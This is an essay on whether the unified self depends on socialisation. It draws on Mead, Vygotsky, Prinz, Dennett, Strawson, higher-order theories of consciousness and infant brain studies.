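# Does the Unified Self Depend on Society? Evidence from Child Development, Split Brains and Dissociation

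## What do consciousness, self and unity mean here?

The unity of the self is the apparent fact that one individual does all of a person's perceiving, deciding and remembering. A driver at a red light sees people crossing, hears the radio and feels the warm steering wheel, and all of this seems to come to one person, who set out that morning and will soon decide to pull away. Philosophers have argued about this unity for about four centuries. René Descartes could find no parts in himself as a thinking thing, and inferred that the mind is not material, since anything material has parts. David Hume's principles implied that a mind is only "a bundle of different perceptions", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) recounts that Hume admitted in an appendix that something in his system did not fit. Immanuel Kant rejected Descartes's inference but agreed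 that the mind is unified, and thought it could achieve this unity only by applying certain basic concepts to its experience.

These philosophers looked for the source of unity mainly inside the individual mind. Others have since held that a child becomes a self through dealings with other people. Surgeons have also separated the brain hemispheres of some patients, and psychiatrists describe people who seem to live as several individuals. This raises the questions of how much of the unity of the self people learn from one another, and how the parts of a mind behave when they are not integrated. Neither question has a clear answer until "self" and "unity" are defined, because each word covers several things, and a person may have one of them without the others.

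### Four things that might depend on society

When a six-year-old falls and skins her knee, she feels pain. That feeling is an example of phenomenal consciousness: there is something it is like to feel the pain, as there is something it is like to see red, whether or not she thinks about it. Philosophers contrast this with access consciousness, Ned Block's term for having information available for report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour. The two usually occur together, since a child in pain can also say that it hurts and favour the other leg. But Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, point out that access consciousness is defined by what a mental state does and phenomenal consciousness by how it feels.

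The girl also knows that she is the one who hurts, and she looks up to see whether her father has noticed. That takes self-consciousness, the ability to think of oneself as oneself, including as the object of other people's thoughts. Some writers use the word for something more basic. Zahavi (2015), in *Self and other*, argues that every experience has "for-me-ness", meaning that the girl lives through her pain in a way that nobody else can, even if she never reflects on it. Zahavi counts this as a minimal form of self. Here, for-me-ness falls under phenomenal consciousness, because a newborn could have it without being able to think about itself.

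At supper she tells her grandmother that she was winning, that the gravel was slippery and that she hardly cried. The episode becomes part of her narrative self, the account a person builds and tells of who they are, were and will be. The philosopher Marya Schechtman holds that having a narrative self doesn't require composing an autobiography, only understanding the episodes of one's life by their place in an unfolding story. Zahavi replies that people can interpret themselves this way only if their experiences are already their own, and some narrative theorists now concede this.

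A person is a being that takes part in social life as an accountable individual among others. When a girl runs on gravel after her father told her not to, he treats her as a person by blaming her, though he does not blame the dog that ran beside her. Christine Korsgaard, as Zahavi summarises her, holds that people constitute their identities by acting, which includes taking on social roles and fitting them into one coherent life. The number of persons may differ from the number of subjects of experience. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter thinks that a split-brain patient, someone in whom surgeons have completely cut the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, typically has two minds but is still one person.

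How surprising it is to claim that society makes the self therefore depends on what "self" means. Few would dispute the claim for the story the girl tells at supper, since she tells it in a language she learned from others. The claim is startling when applied to her pain. The psychologist Wolfgang Prinz applies it even there, concluding that a human being to whom nobody had ever attributed a self would have no consciousness at all. Zahavi finds this absurd. He holds that who we are is "both made and found", with norms and stories belonging to the part that is made and experience to the part that is found.

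People often call the self a product of social conditioning. Here that means socialisation, the learning of language, norms, roles and self-description through dealings with other people. The girl is socialised when she picks up the word "graze", learns that people are expected to say sorry, and hears often enough that she is brave. The phrase can be confused with conditioning in Ivan Pavlov's sense, which pairs one stimulus with another, as when a dog that regularly hears a bell before food comes to salivate at the bell. If the girl tenses up the next time she sees the path, she has been conditioned in Pavlov's sense, and no one else needed to be involved.

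### Three ways of depending on society

Society may enable a capacity, meaning that the capacity would not develop without society. It may shape a capacity that would have developed anyway. Or dealings with other people may constitute the capacity, meaning that they are part of what the capacity is, so nothing could count as having it without them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) draws the main distinction, between causal and constitutive construction. Social activity causally constructs a thing if it brings the thing into existence, keeps it there or controls its typical properties, which covers both enabling and shaping. It constitutively constructs a thing if the thing could not possibly be what it is without that activity. A watch is causally constructed. In practice no watch comes about unless somebody has the idea of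 one, but an object with all the works of a watch could conceivably have always lain on a heath. A cocktail party is constitutively constructed because, as John Searle points out, a gathering is a cocktail party only if people take it to be one, so no arrangement of bodies and glasses would be enough by itself.

Personhood, as defined above, is closer to the cocktail party. Being accountable to others requires other people and a practice of holding people to account, so personhood depends on society more or less by definition, and no experiment is needed to show it. Pain is closer to the watch, if society helps make it at all. Self-consciousness and the narrative self are harder to place, and most of the argument is about them.

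*Can social interaction constitute social cognition?* (De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher, 2010) makes a related distinction between contextual, enabling and constitutive roles that social interaction can play in how people understand one another. *The interactive brain hypothesis* (Di Paolo and De Jaegher, 2012) uses a jigsaw puzzle as an illustration. Changes in the lighting affect how efficiently someone solves the puzzle but do not determine the result, so their role is contextual. Having learned to handle and group the pieces is a past enabling condition, and having good enough eyesight is a present one. If a castaway needed other people only in the past, to acquire self-consciousness, she keeps it on the island, as she keeps her language, but if she needs them continuously, she may lose it.

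Herschbach objects in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition* that this taxonomy is not clearly drawn, and the jigsaw example partly supports this. Sorting the pieces by colour could count as making the solving possible or as part of the solving. The boundary between shaping and the other two kinds of dependence is clearer, but it is the one people most often get wrong when they interpret evidence.

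Di Paolo and De Jaegher cite a 2003 study by Goldstein and colleagues on carers who respond emotionally to a baby's sounds as the baby makes them. This feedback shapes how the sounds mature, towards better-formed syllables and faster transitions from consonant to vowel. The study is good evidence that other people influence the form of babbling. To show that society enables babbling, a researcher would also need evidence on whether babies who never get such feedback fall silent. The study gives even less support to the claim that the carer's response is part of what babbling is, since a baby may also babble alone in a cot. Similarly, the father's fussing over the girl's knee may well affect how she describes the pain, and perhaps how bad it feels, but it does not follow that a child whom nobody ever comforted would feel no pain.

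Enabling claims can also be trivially true. No infant survives without care, so every human capacity, including digestion, depends on other people in that sense. The interesting claims are about something more specific, such as language or being spoken to as "you", and specify what would be missing without it.

Zahavi and Higgins disagree less on this point than they may seem to. Zahavi accepts that infants live among others from the start, and denies only that for-me-ness consists in any relation to them. Higgins (2018), in *The ‘We’ in ‘Me’*, replies that carers help to constitute an infant's experiences from the earliest moments of conscious life, so the minimal self does not come first. But Higgins grants that for-me-ness is necessary for consciousness, and does not derive it from social life. They mostly disagree about whether the minimal self comes first in development, and about how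 much of a human self for-me-ness alone can explain.

### Kinds of unity

"Unity" needs the same treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject lists ten senses and adds that there are more. Five matter for the two questions:

- Subject unity is the condition in which all the experiences in a system belong to one subject. de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, express it in terms of first-person perspectives: a system with exactly one has subject unity, and a system with several lacks it.
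- Phenomenal unity is the felt togetherness of experiences. There is something it is like for the girl to feel the sting while seeing the blood, beyond what each is like alone.
- Access unity holds when pieces of information are jointly available to the whole system. The girl can report the sting and the blood together, reason from both, and act on both.
- Unified control of action means that one set of intentions governs the body. Her hands push her up and her legs carry her to her father, while her voice calls out to him.
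- Unity over time connects the girl on the path with the girl at supper who remembers falling.

Bayne and Chalmers set subject unity aside as trivial because whatever one subject experiences at a time belongs, by definition, to one subject. Whether all the experiences in one brain or body belong to one subject is a more substantive question, because we don't know in advance how many subjects are present, and definitions don't settle the number. Bayne and Chalmers defend the thesis that all of a subject's experiences at a time are necessarily felt together. *On Bayne and Chalmers’ Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) argues that the standard formulation of this thesis never specifies what a subject is, and that every plausible definition makes the thesis trivially true.

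Access unity can fail while experience, as far as anyone can tell, stays whole. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling showed viewers a grid of twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a quarter of a second. After the letters had vanished, a tone signalled which row to report, and viewers got an average of 3.3 of its four letters right, whichever row it was. They couldn't have known which row to prepare, so about ten letters must have been available when the tone sounded. But when Sperling asked for the entire grid, viewers managed only 4.5 letters. A viewer can therefore have access to the top row and access to the bottom row without having access to both together. Bayne and Chalmers see no reason to think that phenomenal unity breaks down as well, because there is still something it is like to see the whole grid, whether its cells look like sharp letters or hazy patches. They allow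 that the viewer may instead have access to everything briefly, until the act of reporting destroys that access.

Sperling's letter counts measure only what people could report, so they cannot confirm that people experienced the grid as a whole. That claim rests on a judgement about what seeing the grid must be like. Bayne and Chalmers used similar reasoning to argue that split-brain patients have a unified experience whose contents they cannot access together. Bayne later gave this up, partly because failures of access are the strongest behavioural evidence that experience has divided.

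Separate subjects can act in a unified way. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs tilt it, pause and turn together, following one plan while each has their own experiences. De Haan and colleagues consider whether the same could be true of split-brain patients, who respond in a more unified way than they perceive. Two agents who synchronise their behaviour could produce that pattern, but so could one agent whose experience is badly integrated, like a film with the sound out of sync.

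Experiences can be unified at one time without being unified over time. If the fall had also concussed the girl and she had forgotten it by supper, the sting and the sight of blood would still have been unified on the path. Locke tied being the same person to having the "same consciousness" across time, which many readers take to mean remembering earlier experiences from the inside. Kant thought that this was not sufficient, because each subject in a series might pass its thoughts to the next, and the last would remember all the earlier subjects' experiences without having had them. Dissociative identity disorder is a diagnosis marked by two or more distinct identity states and gaps in memory. Some philosophers think that it disrupts a patient's self-consciousness, meaning the awareness of being a single self, but leaves the unity of experience intact.

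### Where the two questions meet

When adults ask a child who spilled the milk, she learns to answer under one name for what both her hands do and for what she did an hour ago. If the unity of a self consists partly of such habits, they might survive the loss of the integration that normally accompanies them. A mind whose parts had been separated might still act and speak as one, because every part had learned to live as the same person and because family and friends still treated that person as one. The neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen remarked on the "social ordinariness" of split-brain patients, who mostly behave like other people and report feeling unchanged. If unity is partly learned, their ordinariness is weaker evidence for a single subject of experience than it seems. If learning contributes nothing, their ordinariness must have another explanation, such as the deeper nerve pathways that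 the surgeons left intact, or small outward movements that pass information from one hemisphere to the other.

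## Why think that the self is made in dealings with other people?

The American philosopher George Herbert Mead gave one of the most detailed arguments that people get their selves, and the unity of those selves, from the groups they live in. *Mind Self and Society* (Mead, 1934) sets out the argument at length, but it appeared after Mead's death and consists of students' notes and selections from unpublished manuscripts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead* explains. Its exact wording is therefore less reliable than that of the papers Mead published, though the central claim is the same in both.

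### Taking the attitudes of others

In *Mind Self and Society*, Mead starts with animals. When one dog gets ready to attack another, the second dog shifts its stance, which makes the first dog change its own. Mead calls this a conversation of gestures, where a gesture is the beginning of an act to which another animal responds. In Mead's view, neither dog means anything by its posture, because neither has the other's response in mind. A man who shakes his fist in somebody's face usually has that person's response in mind. Mead calls a gesture a significant symbol when it tends to arouse the same response in the person making it as in the other person, and language consists of such symbols.

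Mead pointed out in a 1925 paper, *The Genesis of the Self and Social Control*, that speech is well suited to making people respond to themselves as others would, because speakers hear their own words much as listeners do. Someone who starts to make an unpleasant remark may react to it as its target would, realise how cruel it is, and stop. Mead admits that a lot of what a voice conveys doesn't affect the speaker as it affects the listener. For example, a bully's tone may frighten the victim without frightening the bully.

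From here the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To be self-conscious is to be an object to oneself as well as a subject.
2. Individuals cannot become objects to themselves directly. They can do it only by taking the attitudes that others take towards them.
3. Taking those attitudes requires communication in which speakers respond to their own words as their listeners would.
4. Communication of that kind arises only in social life.
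5. Self-consciousness therefore arises only in social life.

The third premise is vulnerable because Mead supports it mainly by the lack of a known alternative. *Mind Self and Society* quotes him as saying, "I know of no other form of behavior than the linguistic" in which individuals become objects to themselves. A chimpanzee that uses a mirror to inspect a mark on its own forehead looks like a counterexample, and Edwardes (2019), in *The Origins of Self*, notes that the number of species known to recognise themselves in mirrors keeps growing. Mead could reply that the chimpanzee has made an object only of its body. Edwardes finds no evidence that any animal except a human can imagine how others see it, the ability that interests Mead.

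The attitudes that people take over from others make up what Mead calls the "me". In small children these attitudes are not yet organised. A child at play sells herself something as a shopkeeper and then arrests herself as a policeman, and nothing about one role determines the next. In a ball game, a child playing first base must know what the fielder and the catcher will do and what they expect of her, and the rules tie all these roles together. Mead calls the organised attitudes of a whole group the "generalised other", and in *Mind Self and Society* he says it gives individuals their "unity of self". Owning property also depends on the generalised other. A dog will fight for a bone, but someone who says "this is mine" relies on an attitude that everyone in the community shares, including the speaker.

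Mead adds the "I", the individual's response to the "me". Without it, people would only echo their communities. A player may know exactly what the team wants and still not know whether the next throw will be brilliant or a mistake. People experience the "I" only after the act, as a memory, and by then it has become part of a "me". Mead thinks that without both phases of the self there could be no conscious responsibility and nothing new in experience.

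This argument is about self-consciousness and also about being a person, since Mead says people have personalities because they belong to communities. He denies that it covers phenomenal consciousness. Only the sufferer has access to a toothache, but having one "is not what we mean by self-consciousness", and someone running from a pursuer may be too absorbed in running to have any consciousness of self.

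Mead is less clear about the kind of dependence involved. He can imagine a prisoner in solitary confinement for life who still thinks and keeps himself company, but he cannot conceive of a self that arose without society. That makes other people a past enabling condition, as they were for the castaway who keeps her language. Yet Mead also says that "selves can only exist in definite relationships to other selves", which sounds constitutive. The two statements are consistent only if the prisoner's imagined listeners count as other selves. If they do, the constitutive claim is much weaker than it sounds, because no other people need to be present.

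The claim about unity goes further than the argument for self-consciousness. Mead holds that the structure of a complete self reflects the structure of the society it grew up in, and that a personality can split along the lines between a person's social groups. His example in *Mind Self and Society* is a professor of education who disappeared and later turned up in a logging camp, with no memory of the rest of his life. Mead says a "multiple personality is in a certain sense normal" because everyone is one thing to one acquaintance and something else to another. He gives no source for the professor's story, which fits his explanation but hardly tests it. The story also concerns memory and roles, and gives no reason to think that the professor's experiences at any one moment were disunified.

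### From talking to others to talking to oneself

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky reached a similar view by studying children. His best-known example is pointing. An infant reaches for something too far away, the mother takes this as a request and fetches it, and the child gradually comes to reach in order to direct her. The gesture means something to the mother before it does to the child. In *Genesis of Higher Mental Functions*, Vygotsky (1931) generalises this into a law that he credits to the French psychologist Pierre Janet: children come to apply to themselves the forms of behaviour that others first applied to them. People first use signs to affect others and only later to affect themselves. Children also draw conclusions in arguments with one another before they do so in private reflection.

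Vygotsky's evidence came largely from children who talk to themselves. Preschoolers talked aloud while trying to understand a problem or plan what to do. Older children studied the problem silently before solving it, but when asked what they had been thinking, they gave answers that resembled the preschoolers' talk. Vygotsky concluded that the talk had become silent thought. In another experiment, he put children who talked to themselves among deaf children or speakers of a foreign language, and most of them stopped. The company should have made little difference if the talk had been only for the child's own use, so their private talk seems to have begun as talk to others and not yet become fully separate from it.

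The argument is that verbal thinking comes from conversation, because children use speech socially before they use it silently, and silent speech keeps some features of social speech. The evidence supports this fairly well, but the older children's answers are weaker support than they look. The children had to reply in words, so their answers would have sounded like speech whatever form their thinking took.

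The conclusion also does not cover all thinking. Vygotsky (1934), in *Thinking and Speech*, accepts that small children think before their thinking is connected with speech, and that apes have intellect and speech-like calls but no connection between the two. Mead went further and said that people can think at all only by taking the attitude of the generalised other. On Vygotsky's evidence, that claim is too strong unless "thinking" means thinking in words. Vygotsky's argument applies to the part of self-consciousness that works through language, such as telling oneself to slow down, and to the narrative self, which depends on words. Some psychologists extend the idea to metacognition and suggest that people learn from one another how to judge their own states of mind. Vygotsky's argument has no bearing on whether a child without language can feel pain.

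### Agency, accountability and the story of a life

In *Open Minds* (2012), Wolfgang Prinz argues that children understand other people as acting for goals before they understand themselves that way. Most people assume the reverse, that they know their own intentions first and then infer that others have them too. On Prinz's account, adults imitate and respond to what a baby does, so the baby sees its own actions reflected in someone else's behaviour. Adults also talk about what the baby wants and means to do. In time, the child starts to explain its own actions by goals and intentions, as it and everyone else already do with other people's actions. Children who come to see themselves as having intentions start to plan, give reasons and restrain themselves. They thereby become the kind of agents that others took them to be, so Prinz does not conclude that agency is an illusion.

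Prinz's argument about how people come to think of themselves as agents concerns self-consciousness, but he extends it to consciousness itself. For that he needs the further premise that there is no experience unless something in the mind represents a self who is having it. Mead would reject that premise, since he thought that pain and pleasure could occur without being experiences of a self. Edwardes also stops short of Prinz's conclusion. He argues that the self people are aware of is a model, which they build in response to the models of them that other people offer, and that we rely on others "even to let us know we are a self". But he also posits an "actual self" that is not a model and remains hidden from awareness, so on his account society doesn't make everything we call the self.

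An older argument comes from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, which calls "person" a forensic, or legal, term because we use it to assign actions and their merit. Praise and punishment are just only if they fall on whoever did the deed, and only a being that understands a law and can be conscious of the deed as its own can answer for it. Locke therefore defines a person as a being of that kind, and holds that the same person continues for as long as the consciousness does. He imagines two consciousnesses that have no access to each other, one running a body by day and the other by night, and counts them as two persons. Schechter, who counts a split-brain patient as one person, puts more weight than Locke does on how someone lives among others.

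Locke's argument, often cited in support of the social self, supports it only partly. It concerns the level of the person, where dependence on society is least controversial. Locke also thought that accountability ought to follow the facts about consciousness. Human courts punish a man for what he did when drunk, even if he remembers none of it, because they can't tell whether he is lying, but Locke expected that on Judgement Day nobody would have to answer for what he knew nothing of. A theorist of the social self must add that being held to account helps produce the continuity that Locke took for granted. That is plausible for a child who learns to admit to what she did an hour ago, but it is a claim about development, which Locke's analysis of the word "person" can't establish.

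In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1992) compares the self to a centre of gravity. He thinks both are abstractions, and that people use the self to make sense of what human beings do. Looking for it in the brain, in his view, is like looking for a chair's centre of gravity among its atoms. A centre of gravity has a position but no mass or colour, and it can move without passing through the places in between, as a water jug's does when someone sticks chewing gum on the handle. Nobody has ever seen one, but it helps to explain why a lamp doesn't tip over.

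Dennett rejects the obvious objection that a fictional self needs a real self to invent it. He imagines a computer that writes novels and, by stipulation, is not conscious. The story it writes begins "Call me Gilbert." He then supposes that the computer has wheels and a camera, and that its story follows what happens to it. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert is soon hit with a baseball bat in the story. If someone lets it out of a locked cupboard, it sends a note of thanks signed "Gilbert". Readers can then follow the life of a self, although no self wrote the story. Dennett holds that human brains produce selves in much the same way, by telling a story that is never quite finished and can be revised later. On his view, a single body has two selves when its story makes much better sense with two central characters than with one, just as a novelist's inconsistent books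 may leave readers with two versions of one hero.

Dennett's argument applies only to the narrative self. Because he stipulates that the robot has no experiences, the Gilbert example shows that a narrative self could exist without phenomenal consciousness, but it can't show that phenomenal consciousness depends on stories. The argument also gives other people a smaller role than Mead's does. Dennett speculates, adapting an idea from the psychologist Julian Jaynes, that human ancestors asked one another for help before anyone thought to ask himself a question. But the analogy between selves and centres of gravity would hold even for a creature that had only ever interpreted itself.

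Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, argues that the self is an abstraction, like the equator or the dollar, and that abstractions are not illusions. This is his reply to some critics who think he calls the self unreal. Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, keeps Dennett's comparison of the self to a centre of gravity but argues that the gravity is psychological rather than narrative. If that is right, someone with settled wants and beliefs could have a self in Dennett's sense without ever having put them into a narrative.

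### The circularity objection

The physicist Ernst Mach once climbed onto a bus after a tiring journey, saw a man getting on at the other end, and thought what a shabby schoolteacher he was. Mach was looking at himself in a mirror. He had seen himself clearly enough, but he learned nothing about himself until he realised that the man was him. A child who hears her father call somebody brave is in the same position if she doesn't know that he means her. This creates a problem for any theory on which children first learn that they are selves by taking over other people's views of them:

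1. To take someone's view as a view of me, I must recognise that I am the one they are viewing.
2. I can recognise this only by matching something about the one they are viewing with something I already know about myself.
3. If I know that other thing only from someone's view of me, I must already have recognised that view as being about me, and so on without end.
4. Some of my self-awareness must therefore come from somewhere other than people's views of me.

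The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1968 that not all self-knowledge can rest on identifying some object as oneself. The German philosopher Dieter Henrich had already raised a similar objection to the theory that self-consciousness arises when a subject turns its attention to itself, because the subject would already need to know that what it was attending to was itself. Zahavi draws on this tradition to defend for-me-ness. On his view, the girl doesn't first notice a pain and then work out whose it is.

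In *The Social Self*, Mead (1913) grants that a "me" is inconceivable without an "I", but holds that we can only presuppose the "I", because anyone who tries to observe it finds another "me". He also argues that the running awareness of what we are doing, which accompanies much of conscious life, is an inner reply to our own conduct, modelled on other people's replies. A child, for example, judges her behaviour good or bad in the remembered words of her parents. Other philosophers had taken this awareness for the self's direct knowledge of itself, but Mead holds that it vanishes when something outside us absorbs us completely.

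That may well explain why self-criticism can sound like a parent, but not how the child knows that the behaviour was hers. Mead relies on memory here, but remembering who did it helps only if she remembers that person as herself, and then the regress starts again.

Mead's own account of speech offers a better defence. A child hears her own words and responds to them without having to identify the speaker. She can also learn to turn round at the sound of her name before she understands that it is a name, let alone hers. Training of this kind could explain, without circularity, much of the behaviour that goes with self-consciousness. But at some point she must be able to think "they mean me", and even a reliable habit of turning round doesn't amount to having that thought.

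Many defenders of the social self therefore accept that a minimal bodily self comes first. A baby feels its limbs from the inside before it understands anyone's opinion of it, and moving its arm feels different from having someone else move it. It can feel these things without identifying anybody. When the father touches the grazed knee and says "you've hurt yourself", the word "you" can attach to something the girl already feels. She learns from others that the one who feels this is also the child everybody can see, who has a name and is one among many.

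This reply stops the regress, but if it is right, other people don't create the subject of experience or its most basic awareness of itself. Mead can accept this, because he left experiences like the toothache out of his account from the start. It is a much bigger problem for Prinz, because it removes the reason for extending his argument to consciousness itself.

The objection shows that other people's views can't be the source of all self-awareness, but it doesn't show that a bodily self is enough for the rest. A baby may feel its arm from the inside for months without realizing that other people can see it. To understand that other people have opinions about them, children may still need the kind of dealings that Mead and Vygotsky describe. We need evidence to tell whether they do, and which dealings they need.

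### Does a self need a story, or even unity?

Galen Strawson, a British philosopher, makes a different argument against the narrative view. He argues that people's sense of themselves as a single mental subject doesn't depend on a life story. In the *London Review of Books*, Strawson (1996) writes that people ordinarily seem to think of the self as a thing, as mental, as single, as having a personality, as distinct from everything else, as a subject of experience and perhaps as an agent. He thinks a genuine sense of self could remain without the sense of having a personality or of being single over long periods. Someone who is exhausted or has just woken up, for example, may feel like a bare point of view with no personality.

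Strawson offers himself as an example of the second. "I have no sense of my life as a narrative with form", he writes, and he has little interest in his own past. In January he was anxious about a lecture he had to give in March, although he had no sense that the inner "me" of January would be there to give it. He attributes the anxiety to an inborn concern for the future that doesn't depend on such a sense. When he attends to his thinking, he finds a series of fresh starts with gaps between them, and he suspects that others would find the same if they looked.

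One honest report of this kind is enough to refute the claim that everybody lives by a story, though not the claim that most people do. But introspection is fallible, as Strawson acknowledges, and he may be misdescribing his own experience. Dennett could also reply that his theory never required people to feel like characters in a novel, and that friends who try to make sense of Strawson will find one fairly consistent individual at the centre of what he does, whether or not Strawson takes an interest in that individual. This reply preserves the self as an abstraction, but it makes the person's own storytelling less important and brings Dennett's view closer to Sebo's.

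Strawson's example is not evidence that a sense of self can develop without other people. He learned to speak, read philosophy and answer to a name like everyone else, and an adult without a life story may still use abilities he acquired with other people. Strawson believes that theorists of culture underestimate how much of human nature is genetic, but his report about the lecture doesn't establish that they do. His objection separates the narrative self from the sense of being a subject, but doesn't establish where either comes from. He also separated self-consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. When an editing error made the article say that a subject of experience has to be self-conscious, Strawson wrote to correct it, saying that anything that can feel pain is a subject of experience.

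Strawson is more willing to give up the self's unity over time than its unity at a moment. He thinks people feel torn between two desires because one subject has both, even though they may describe themselves as divided. This persuasively describes what conflict feels like, but it doesn't settle how many subjects a body contains, because if there were two, each could feel like a single subject.

The American psychologist Kenneth Gergen questions whether people should want to be unified. In *There is no unified self*, he traces this ideal through Western history, from the Christian emphasis on inner purity and the rationalist effort to rid thought of contradictions to the twentieth century, when it flourished. He treats theories of what lies "behind the eyeballs" as cultural inventions, and proposes to judge them by whether they contribute to well-being, what is lost through them and whom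 they oppress. By that test, he thinks the desire for unity is a mistake in a world that changes quickly and requires people to work with others who differ from them.

If Gergen is right, some of what looks like a fact about the mind is a standard that people try to meet. A man who is stern at work and silly with his children may feel that only one of the two can be the real him, and play down the difference when he tells his life story. He might feel no need to in a culture that expected people to behave differently with different people. Mead had already called such variation normal. But the history of an ideal is not evidence about what people who never held it can do. Gergen's argument also concerns consistency of character and belief, not the kind of unity that the driver at the red light has. A driver who stopped caring about being consistent would still hear the radio while watching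 the light turn green.

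## Can there be consciousness without socialisation?

Mead thought that someone could have a toothache without being self-conscious, so his theory does not imply that an unsocialised child would feel no pain. Wolfgang Prinz's theory does imply this, and there is a serious argument for it. Its premises are that a mental state is conscious only if the creature that has it also represents itself as having it, and that human beings learn from other people to represent their own mental states. It follows that an unsocialised human being would represent none of her mental states and would experience nothing, not even pain when she screamed and pulled her hand out of a flame.

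The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

### Must a conscious mind represent its own states?

The first premise comes from higher-order theories of consciousness, which try to explain how a mind can register something without experiencing it. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, can often point to a light that they insist they can't see. The American philosopher David Rosenthal would say that they lack the thought that they are seeing a light, and that having this thought would make their seeing conscious. He avoids a regress by holding that the thought itself usually isn't conscious, since that would take a further thought.

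Peter Carruthers, a British philosopher, defended a version of higher-order theory in which a state need only be available to higher-order thoughts to be conscious. But he also held that these thoughts require a grasp of the difference between how things are and how they seem, and he accepted that babies and most animals may therefore have no phenomenal consciousness. He has since abandoned the theory. *Consciousness in the cradle*, a review of infant research by Bayne, Frohlich, Cusack and colleagues (2023), associates traditional higher-order theories with a late onset of consciousness for much the same reason. On late-onset views, experience begins around a child's first birthday at the earliest.

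But a late start alone wouldn't make consciousness social, since children also get their adult teeth late, without being taught. The argument also needs its second premise. *Learning to be conscious* (Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, 2019) offers a theory that supplies both premises.

They assume that neural activity is unconscious in itself, and propose that a brain becomes conscious by learning to redescribe its own activity. Suppose neuron A regularly makes neuron B fire. B's firing carries information about A, but nothing in the brain yet represents the connection between them. If neuron C comes to respond to that connection, other parts of the brain can use the information. On a larger scale, one network learns about the world while a second takes the first one's internal states as input and learns to assess what the first has learned.

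According to Cleeremans and colleagues, the brain learns to predict its own activity, the effects of its actions on the world, and their effects on other people. To predict people, a child has to model states she can't observe, such as what her mother wants. Since her mother is the same kind of creature, this also gives the child a model of what it is to be an agent herself. In their theory, the brain's learning about itself depends on its learning about the world and other people, so phenomenal awareness should require a "sufficiently rich social environment" as well as a powerful brain that never stops learning.

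Cleeremans and colleagues mostly offer evidence that learning changes experience. A wine expert tastes more in a glass than a novice does. Skilled readers who count the letter F in a passage often miss the ones in "of", because they no longer notice such words. These are good examples of learning shaping experience, but they don't establish that learning enables it. Cleeremans and colleagues call the claim that it does more radical, and they admit that there is little evidence that the brain learns about itself at all. The social part of the theory has even less support, because in the two-network design the second network can learn entirely from the first, with no other agent present.

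The theory also requires only very simple representations, which needn't be conscious or involve concepts and can be confined to a small part of the brain. This makes it easier to believe that babies have them. But the simpler a representation is, the less reason there is to think that a child must acquire it from somebody else, which weakens the case that consciousness requires socialisation. Rosenthal likewise thinks the concepts required are minimal enough for infants to have. Some self-representation may even be innate. *Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development* argues from behavioural research that newborns already have an implicit awareness of their own bodies as unified, which becomes an explicit idea of "me" by the second year.

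Other philosophers reject the first premise. Ned Block's objection concerns a woman who thinks she is in pain when she has no pain state for the thought to be about. If it hurts anyway, her experience can't consist in a pain becoming conscious because she represents it, since there is no pain to represent. If it doesn't hurt, the thought isn't enough for experience. Higher-order theorists usually reply that it does hurt, because how her mind appears to her determines what she experiences. That answer is consistent, but it gives up the natural idea that the theory explains what makes an existing pain conscious.

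Several rival theories don't require any self-representation. Recurrent processing theories, for example, tie experience to signals that travel back from later to earlier stages of sensory processing, which children don't have to be taught. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) asked 247 people at two academic conferences which theories they found most promising. Of these, 22% included higher-order theories among their choices, and 39% included global workspace theory, which links consciousness to the availability of information throughout the brain.

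### Evidence from infants

Babies can't say whether they saw something, so researchers look in them for brain responses that accompany conscious seeing in adults. When adults are shown a picture very briefly, their brains produce a late response after about 300 milliseconds. As the picture stays up for longer, this response increases sharply around the point where people begin to report seeing it, rather than growing steadily.

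In a 2013 study, Sid Kouider and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months. The infants watched faces that appeared briefly among other images, which made the faces harder to see, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. All three age groups showed a late slow wave with the abrupt increase. It started after about 750 milliseconds in the older infants and about 900 in the five-month-olds, whose response was also weaker. Paul Gabrielsen reported in a news article that Kouider thought the wave might be present at two months. The neuroscientist Lawrence Ward, who wasn't involved, praised the work but expected researchers to find several patterns of brain activity that correlate with consciousness.

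Kouider took the wave to mean that the baby briefly holds the image in working memory, which is closer to access consciousness than to phenomenal consciousness. A baby might conceivably experience a face without holding it in memory, or hold it in memory without experiencing anything. The result is evidence of experience only if memory and experience occur together in babies, as they usually seem to in adults.

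Younger infants have passed similar tests. Basirat and colleagues played three-month-olds sequences of four vowels in which the last often differed from the others. Once babies are used to this, four identical vowels are a surprise, even though each sound matches the one before. Adults seem to notice this kind of surprise only when they are conscious of the overall pattern. The babies' brains responded to it with a late slow wave after 800 to 1,000 milliseconds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Infant Consciousness* describes related work on the attentional blink, in which people who spot one picture in a rapid stream tend to miss another that follows soon after. At three to five months, the brain responses that accompany spotting a picture are comparable to those in adults but slower.

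Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues combine results of this kind with research on brain networks, attention and the integration of different senses. They conclude that consciousness is probably present in early infancy and may begin before birth. *New research sheds fresh light on mystery of infant consciousness*, Trinity College Dublin's summary of the review, reports that babies are aware of fewer things at once than adults and take longer to grasp what is in front of them, but process the sounds of foreign languages more easily than they will later. If so, growing up among speakers of one language changes what a child hears, partly by narrowing it.

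If the wave indicates experience, Kouider's study is strong evidence against the view that consciousness requires language or an understanding of other minds. It is much weaker evidence against a theory like that of Cleeremans and colleagues, which doesn't specify how much social learning is enough. By five months, a baby has spent hundreds of hours with people who talk and respond to her, which could be enough.

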